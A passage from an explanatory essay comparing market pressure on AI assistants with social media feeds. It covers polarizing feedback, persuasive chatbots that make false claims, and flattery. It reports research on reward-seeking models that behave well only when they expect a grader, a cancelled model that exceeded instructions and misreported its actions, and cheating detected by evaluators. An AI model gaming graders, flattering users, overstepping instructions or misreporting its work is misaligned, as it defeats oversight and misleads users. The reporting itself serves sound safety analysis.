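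The researchers call this a stress test, and the figures shouldn't be read as forecasts. No major assistant is known to have such a lopsided audience. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on only 3 to 4% of questions. Some of the disagreement may also be random, because the team didn't compare two copies trained on the same audience.

Nobody has tested whether users would notice such differences and sort themselves further, so the team simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models. A simpler version, with invented numbers, shows what decides the outcome. Suppose a model sits some distance from the political center and its users sit *k* times as far out. Each round of training moves the model a fraction *r* of the way toward its users, while the company's own rules pull it back by a fraction *m* of its distance from the center:

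new distance = old distance × (1 + *r*(*k* − 1) − *m*)

If *k* is 3 and both *r* and *m* are 0.1, the distance grows by 10% a round and doubles in about seven rounds, as long as there are more partisan users to attract. If the company raises *m* to 0.3, the distance shrinks by 10% a round. In the full simulation, realistic values also led to either outcome, depending on how much political difference users saw between the models.

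Fully pooling feedback from Democrats and Republicans reduced disagreement in a small version of Qwen from 31.9% with separate audiences to 3.8%, though this result comes from a single run. A company can easily pool feedback from its own users. But if Democrats use Claude and Republicans use Grok, pooling would require rival companies to cooperate, and they have commercial reasons not to.

The split seems small so far. Hewitt and colleagues tested six assistants, including versions of Claude and Grok, and found no significant overall difference in how they changed people's opinions. On present evidence, assistants seem better for political beliefs than critics think feeds are. But companies could reverse the choices that produce this advantage, so it weakens the precedent less than a permanent difference between the technologies would.

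### Where assistants could do more harm

A feed selects from what people have already posted, but an assistant writes new text for one reader and can answer each objection as it comes up. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), chatbots often change more minds in political debates than professional debaters who are paid to win. They do it mainly by making many arguments and factual claims, and some of the claims are false. Smithsonian magazine reports that in a study published in Science in December 2025, the chatbots that gave the most information also made the most inaccurate claims.

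Assistants can change people's views quickly. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. By contrast, changing Facebook's ranking for three months had no measurable effect on political attitudes. The comparison is loose because the chatbot was instructed to persuade people and the ranking wasn't designed to. Hewitt and colleagues found smaller changes when assistants had no such instructions. But Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that even ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can shift readers' opinions.

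Assistants can also adapt to a user within a conversation, which feeds can't do. The model that Williams and colleagues trained used this ability to single out vulnerable users. Recommender systems learn about their users too, but they can't ask them questions.

False claims are more dangerous from an assistant than in a feed because users trust the assistant more. Someone who scrolls past a post about a miracle cure knows that a stranger wrote it, but an assistant makes the same claim in answer to the user's own question, and its last ten answers may have been right. If the market fails to discipline assistants, the harm could therefore be greater than it was with feeds.

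### Flaws that users like, dislike or never notice

Whether customers punish a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. The history of feeds is a good guide to how markets will treat flattery by assistants, but it is a poor guide to how they will treat most other ways an assistant can go wrong.

| Flaw | How users respond | Effect on usage figures | Is the history of feeds a good guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
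| Flattery | Many rate it highly and come back | Can look like success | Yes |
| Failed or faked work | They complain or leave once they find it | Usage falls, perhaps late | Only where users can't check the work |
| Good behavior only when the model expects a grader | They don't respond, because they see nothing wrong | None | No |

An assistant's flattery is like a divisive post that draws comments, because both improve the company's figures while making the product worse. The comparison doesn't hold for failed work, which buyers notice and have good reason to complain about. The same is true of faked work only if someone discovers that it was faked.

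Feeds offer no close parallel to an assistant that behaves well only when it expects to be graded, since a recommender system doesn't behave better because someone is watching it. If the assistant recognized every check, no checked use would show its bad behavior, and the customer would never notice it, however often they looked.

### A model that follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. If the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model and an honest one will both tell the truth and get the same score. The researchers tried to tell them apart by changing what the models believed about the grader.

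Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and office memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leaders preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The grader and the leaders also had to disagree, because a model that learned only what the grader rewarded might reasonably conclude that OpenAI wanted the same thing.

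Each copy then had to either keep a promise to be honest or break it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often two versions of o3, from early and late in training, broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it expected the grader to reward, regardless of what OpenAI's leaders preferred. A company that tested it when the model expected honesty to be rewarded would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time.

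These versions had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. The experiments also covered only coding tasks, where tests and graders are common, and the same model might behave differently in ordinary conversation. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training would reliably remove the tendency. Punishing a reward-seeking model for a lie may teach it only that this grader penalizes this lie. They expect the problem to grow as companies train models more on graded tasks, because working out what the grader rewards scores well on almost any task.

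### Who can apply pressure when users can't?

OpenAI canceled a model in September 2026 because of its own tests, before any customer could complain. It had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and offer it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that the model could exceed a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

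Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI money. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help, which customers pay for. OpenAI may still have been thinking of customers, since few people want an assistant that exceeds its instructions. It also had lawsuits and a planned stock market listing to consider. Whatever its motive, OpenAI acted on evidence from its own tests, not from usage.

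By its own account, OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and had held back certain larger training runs until it set stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. Companies that set their own standards can disagree about when to stop, and one that waits may lose business to one that doesn't. Meta made the same complaint when it asked that its rivals face the same limits on teenagers.

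OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra because it misbehaved during them. A model better at guessing what its graders wanted might have passed. Detecting that kind of model takes methods like changing its beliefs or examining its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model never mentioned a grader. Customers can't run such tests because they don't have access to the model's internals.

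The pressure therefore has to come from people who have that access or can demand it, such as safety staff who can block a release, independent evaluators, regulators and courts. Access may not be enough without authority. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup, but OpenAI still released the model.

Customers could still help indirectly by buying only models that a trusted evaluator had approved, much as car buyers rely on crash tests they can't run themselves. Companies would then have a commercial reason to pass the evaluation. But if the evaluator used only ordinary behavioral tests, a reward-seeking model could pass as easily as an honest one.
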